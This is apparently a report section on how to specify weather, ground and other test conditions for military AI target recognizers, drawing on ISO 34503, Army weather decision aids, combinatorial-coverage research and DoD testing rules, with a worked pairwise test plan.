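Once the unit has supplied its hours, vehicles and distances, the program office has to combine them with the weather and the ground in one list of test conditions. It can start from the lists of sensor conditions already written by radar researchers, makers of self-driving vehicles and the Army's weather specialists. Air temperature is a minor entry in two of these lists and missing from the third.

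### Three existing lists

Researchers in automatic target recognition usually sort operating conditions into sensor, target and environment conditions. Their extended operating conditions for the MSTAR radar images are mostly sensor and target conditions. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the training images come from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images from 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Other tests in the paper change the version of a vehicle or add noise to the image. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) leaves out noise and adds articulation, such as a turned turret.

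Scores on these tests can be high. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that a network trained at 17 degrees identified more than 94 percent of vehicles at 30 degrees, and 98.36 percent when the configuration of the vehicles changed. But none of these tests deliberately varies the weather or the ground. According to a survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), researchers have also devised so many versions of the standard and extended conditions that their results can't be compared directly. A contract that asked for good performance "under extended operating conditions" would therefore let the supplier choose which ones.

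ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives makers of self-driving vehicles a more complete list. It specifies how to describe an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive safely. Its three headings are scenery (roads, junctions, road surface), environmental conditions (weather, particles in the air, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Air temperature is one of four entries under weather, alongside wind, rain and snowfall.

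ISO separates the design domain from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle will actually meet. A recognizer's design domain might exclude visibility below 500 m, but a brigade in Poland will still encounter such fog. ISO acknowledges that no practical definition of the design domain will cover everything in the target operational domain. Developers therefore have to state the design domain's boundary objectively and give the vehicle a fallback for when it crosses that boundary. A car can pull over, and a recognizer could warn the operator that the picture is too foggy to trust. ISO also requires developers to check how much of the defined design domain their test scenarios cover.

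The Army's weather aids also rate weather by its effect on the sensor. *Battlefield Weather Effects*, a U.S. Army field manual, tells units to check forecasts of cloud base, visibility, surface wind, temperature and precipitation against threshold values. Army software later automated such checks. According to Conant (2012), in *MyWIDA helps solve complexities of battlespace weather*, the software marks a weapon or sensor green if the weather reduces its effectiveness by less than 25 percent, amber from 25 to 75 percent and red above that. Shirkey (2009), in *Risk Levels for Rule-Based Weather Decision Aids*, an Army Research Laboratory paper, gives an example of a sensor rule that is red below 1 km of visibility and yellow (the same as amber) from 1 to 5 km.

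Shirkey objected that real effectiveness doesn't change in steps. He used a physics-based program to calculate detection ranges for 26 infrared sensors under 4,096 combinations of field of view, target, weather, place, season and time of day, or 106,496 cases in all. He then fitted curves to averages of the results. For a parked tank in ground fog, under a clear winter sky, the share of the normal detection range that remains at visibility V (in km) is

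N(V) = 0.344 + 0.216 ln V + 0.026 (ln V)² − 0.009 (ln V)³

This gives 34 percent at 1 km and 72 percent at 5 km, so effectiveness more than doubles within the yellow band. The curve passes 25 percent at about 0.6 km and 75 percent at about 5.7 km, so the example rule is roughly right for this tank. The rule may not hold elsewhere, because every case had desert sand as the background. The program's detection model predicts what a human observer can find, so thresholds for a learned recognizer would have to come from tests of that recognizer.

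### Covering pairs instead of every combination

All three lists name individual conditions, but a recognizer often fails on a combination of them. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that most software failures come from interactions between only a few parameters. Software testers can therefore find most faults by trying every pair of values at least once, without trying every combination.

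Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech adapted the idea to machine learning. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed using it to compare data sets. Each picture gets labels, such as "night" and "patchy snow", and the researchers count which combinations of labels occur. If D_t is the set of combinations of t labels that occur in data set D, and U_t is the set of all possible ones, the combinatorial coverage is

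CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives an example of coverage for pairs, where t is 2. Four animals each have three yes-or-no features. The features form three pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 12. The animals show 10 of these, so the coverage is 0.83. By the same count, the Nordic videos cover 30 percent of the pair formed by snow and sky, because they show six of its 20 combinations.

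A second measure compares the place where the model learned, S, with the place where it will work, T:

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

This is the share of the combinations at the new place that the training data lack. It is the more useful of the two for the Army, because a unit going to Poland needs to know what is missing for Poland, regardless of gaps elsewhere.

### Does coverage predict performance?

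The best-known test used satellite pictures of aircraft in California, about 22,000 from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north (Cody, 2020). A model trained in the south did worse in the north, while a model trained in the north lost nothing in the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a talk by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), reports that the southern pictures lacked 12 percent of the pairs found in the north, and the northern pictures lacked 2 percent of those found in the south. The smaller northern set therefore had wider coverage and also transferred better. However, this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the right direction.

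Other results support the measure, mostly on easier data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a paper with the same title as the talk, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on handwritten digits was higher for test digits whose combinations all occurred in the training set than for the others. Lanus and Freeman also describe a retraining experiment in which a few images from the new place, chosen to fill gaps in coverage, improved accuracy more than the same number chosen at random.

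In a third experiment, which bears directly on climate, the Virginia Tech group used satellite pictures of aircraft labeled by biome (the type of vegetation and climate), hour, season, image resolution and viewing angle. For each combination of labels, they trained a model from scratch on data without that combination, keeping the amount of data the same, and checked whether it did worse on test pictures with that combination. The table gives p-values, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the missing label had no effect.

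| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

With ten tests, a cautious analyst would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and only biome and hour would remain significant. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect, so season could still matter in a larger study. Biome is closer to the 19 operating environments of the Army's 2008 draft than to the four climatic categories, because it describes vegetation.

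High coverage rules out one kind of gap, but there is also evidence that it does not guarantee accuracy. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that earlier work found the usefulness of these measures "highly dataset-dependent". A more basic difficulty is that ordinary software fails every time the wrong inputs are combined, so a tester needs to try each combination only once, whereas a model learns from repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, therefore counted how often each combination appears in the training data. In their pilot study, uneven counts sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

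### Six factors at four levels

Suppose a program has six factors with four levels each, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. There are 15 ways to choose two factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so there are only 240 pairs. One test condition sets all six factors and covers 15 pairs, so the program needs at least 240/15 = 16 conditions to cover every pair.

The list can't be as short as 16 conditions. If it were, every pair of levels from different factors would occur exactly once, and each level would appear in four conditions. Any condition would then share each of its six levels with three others. Those others would all be different, because a condition that shared two levels with it would repeat a pair. The six factors would therefore need 6 × 3 = 18 other conditions, but there are only 15. The shortest published list has 19. Five factors need exactly 15 other conditions, and a list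 of 16 does exist for them.

Covering triples takes more conditions. The six factors have 1,280 triples of levels, and including them all takes 64 conditions, which is still less than 2 percent of the 4,096 combinations.

### A sample specification

The specification below is for a drone with an ordinary low-light camera and a recognizer that marks trucks 500 m away. The levels are examples.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
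|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatic category, by air temperature during the test | hot: above 43 °C | basic: −32 to 43 °C | cold: −46 to −32 °C | severe cold: below −46 °C |
| Illumination | direct sun | overcast day | moonlight | starlight |
| Visibility | over 10 km | 5 to 10 km | 1 to 5 km | 500 m to 1 km |
| Ground cover | green vegetation | bare soil or sand | patchy snow | full snow |
| Background clutter | open ground | trees or rocks | buildings | other vehicles |
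| Target state | parked in the open | moving | under a net | painted white |

The climatic category is based on the temperature on the day, because sorting by location would count a summer day in Alaska as cold. Visibility below 500 m is outside the design domain because, in such conditions, a black truck 500 m away keeps less than 2 percent of its contrast against the sky. A buyer who cares about other distances would add distance as a seventh factor.

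Some pairs can't occur, or occur so rarely that nobody should wait for them:

| Excluded pairs | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hot with patchy snow, hot with full snow | Snow does not last at 43 °C |
| Hot with moonlight, hot with starlight | The hot-dry cycle is down to 42 °C by 8 p.m. |
| Cold with green vegetation, severe cold with green vegetation | Grass and crops are dormant or buried (evergreen trees count as clutter) |
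| Severe cold with an overcast day | The lowest temperatures need clear skies |

That leaves 233 pairs. The office should exclude the other seven from the count, because otherwise even the best possible test would reach only 97 percent coverage. Dropping them also removes 1,472 of the 4,096 combinations. All seven involve the climatic category, so it is useful for ruling out scenes even though it doesn't describe what a scene looks like. The hot nights and the overcast severe cold are rare but possible, so a planner should check them against local records before excluding them.

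A list of 23 conditions covers the 233 pairs. Sixteen of them cover every pair among the five factors other than climate, and each of the 16 is assigned a climatic category it can occur in. This leaves a few pairs that involve the category, which the other seven conditions cover. Here are four of the 23, each with a place and time where a team could look for it.

| Category | Illumination | Visibility | Ground | Clutter | Target | Where and when |
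|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | direct sun | 5 to 10 km | bare soil | buildings | painted white | Yuma, July afternoon |
| Basic | moonlight | 1 to 5 km | green vegetation | buildings | under a net | Aberdeen, humid summer night near full moon |
| Cold | direct sun | 1 to 5 km | patchy snow | other vehicles | moving | Fort Greely, February, in snow raised by a convoy |
| Severe cold | direct sun | 500 m to 1 km | full snow | trees | under a net | Fort Greely, January noon, in ice fog |

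At 100 vehicles per condition, the list requires 2,300 trials, with at least 400 at each level of illumination. The vehicles have to differ, and each condition should come from at least two sites, since recognizers often do worse at a new site.

The list has two weaknesses. First, its 23 conditions can include at most 460 of the 1,173 triples that remain possible, or 39 percent. A white truck on full snow under an overcast sky is one such triple, and the list includes it only if those levels happened to be combined. A planner who knows of a dangerous triple should add it. Second, if recognition is poor in one condition, any of its 15 pairs could be the cause, so the tester has to repeat the condition with one factor changed at a time.

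For the brigade in Poland, the category factor has only one level, because the whole country is in the basic category. The office can drop that factor, and 16 conditions then cover all 160 remaining pairs. The seven extra conditions in the worldwide list add no new pairs among light, visibility, ground, clutter and target, and they require trips to Arizona and Alaska. A buyer could replace most of them with a chamber test in which the scene stays the same. The chamber test would miss scenes that occur only in extreme heat or extreme cold, such as ice fog around a running engine, which is the best reason for keeping the category in a worldwide list.

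### Using climate data for weights, site and month

An analyst needs to weight the scores from the 16 conditions by expected exposure. The list leaves out most combinations, so the analyst has to estimate the effect of each level and combine the estimates according to how often each level occurs. This assumes that the effects add, so if the recognizer scores much worse on a pair of levels than their separate effects predict, that pair needs its own weight.

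The shares can come from climate records, but the snow shares in this table are made up. At 52 degrees north in mid-January, the sun is up for about 8 of 24 hours, or 34 percent.

| Ground in January | Share of hours | In daylight | In the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snow | 35% | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Patchy snow | 25% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| No snow | 40% | 13.6% | 26.4% |

Patchy snow in the dark accounts for 16.5 percent of the month, or about 123 hours, which is more than full snow in daylight accounts for. Multiplying the shares is safe here because snow cover changes little between day and night, but it would be wrong for fog, which forms before dawn. The planner then adjusts the weights for when the unit flies and when the opponent moves.

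The same records help to choose a site. Suppose the team still needs melting, patchy snow in starlight. In interior Alaska the snow usually melts in late April, but at 64 degrees north the sun no longer sinks 18 degrees below the horizon after about April 10, so the sky never gets fully dark. Vermont has both patchy snow and fully dark nights in early April. Interior Alaska would have both in October, when the first thin snow falls.

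Choosing the right month also shortens the wait. If each day has a 9 percent chance of fog, independent of other days, a team must stay 25 days for a 90 percent chance of at least one foggy day. In a month with a 20 percent daily chance, it must stay 11 days. Foggy days come in spells, so both figures are too low, but their ratio is a fair guide to the relative wait.

### What the Pentagon requires

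The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing of systems with AI, which checks whether a system works when its users operate it. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the kind of training described at the start of this report, so it covers a vehicle detector. It excludes generative AI.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must represent operations and also include examples unlike the training data, to check robustness to changing operational and environmental conditions. Test plans must describe how the test data relate to the training data, including the "coverage of data across expected operational conditions". Testers must also define the whole operational space and collect evidence across it.

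The Department of Defense manual gives two examples of how to measure whether a test is adequate. One is how much the test data differ from the training data. The other is the "presence or absence of feature interactions" in a data set compared with the operational environment, which amounts to combinatorial coverage, though the manual does not use that term here. The manual also lists combinatorial testing among the scientific methods that testing should use.

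The manual names no specific conditions, such as snow, darkness or temperature, and its references include neither AR 70-38 nor MIL-STD-810. It also sets no minimum coverage. An office could therefore satisfy it with the sample specification above or with a much weaker list labeled as the operational space.

Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it (CSIAC, 2025). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, before the operational tests that the manual covers. The department followed it with a guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025, which went online in February 2026 (Department of Defense, 2025). On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department describes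 the methods and tools as "still emerging" and says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

### Too many factors, missing factors and field time

Six factors may be far too few, since distance, camera height, sun angle, dust, paint, region and season could all matter. With four levels each, the combinations run into the millions, but the number of pairs grows much more slowly. Ten three-level factors, for instance, have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of levels. Lanus and Freeman point out that the length of a test list covering every pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so doubling the factors adds a modest number of conditions. A program could also shorten the list by dropping viewing angle if it found no detectable effect, as in the satellite picture experiment. Lists covering triples or larger groups soon become long, however,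 and nobody has established that most recognizer failures come from pairs, as most software failures do.

The harder objection is that a list of factors may be incomplete. Users want a recognizer because it may cope with situations its makers did not foresee, and Lanus and Freeman describe a resistance to drawing boundaries around such an "open universe". For example, a list made in summer may omit tire tracks in snow. A partial remedy is to use the network's embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a picture, and similar pictures get similar numbers. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a software tool, defines coverage as how well a data set fills the relevant regions of the space of embeddings. Testers can look at the pictures in a thinly filled region and may discover a new factor. But the method can only examine existing pictures, and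 a network that ignores tire tracks may give similar embeddings to pictures with and without them.

For that reason, the list has to grow after the recognizer enters service. The Department of Defense expects the independent test set to become more comprehensive over time and requires testers to document unexpected outcomes. If operators report a false alarm on tire tracks, for example, the office can add tire tracks to the list and work out which new pairs the test set lacks.

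Field time is expensive, especially when a crew must wait for conditions such as moonlit patchy snow. A program can reduce that time by collecting only the data it lacks. In *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) retrained a model on data with different mixes of season, time of day and location. They fitted a smooth statistical surface to the model's accuracy and used it to choose which data to acquire next. For a collection of aerial images with airplanes, this improved the model more than choosing conditions at random. The method needs some labeled images to start, and it applies more directly to training than to testing. A program could still use the same approach to plan tests, spending the next field week on conditions where the estimated miss rate is most uncertain and the expected exposure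 is high.

Existing pictures can also fill some cells. The Virginia Tech group describes a sponsor whose model was trained in the desert and whose next mission is in the Arctic. Their tool would compute which combinations the desert data lack. Depending on the result, the sponsor would use the model, switch to another with better coverage, or collect or synthesize pictures for the gaps and have a person watch the output in the meantime. The manual allows synthetic data in the independent test set. A rendered snowfield can cheaply show which pairs look dangerous, and the crew can then check those pairs on real snow.
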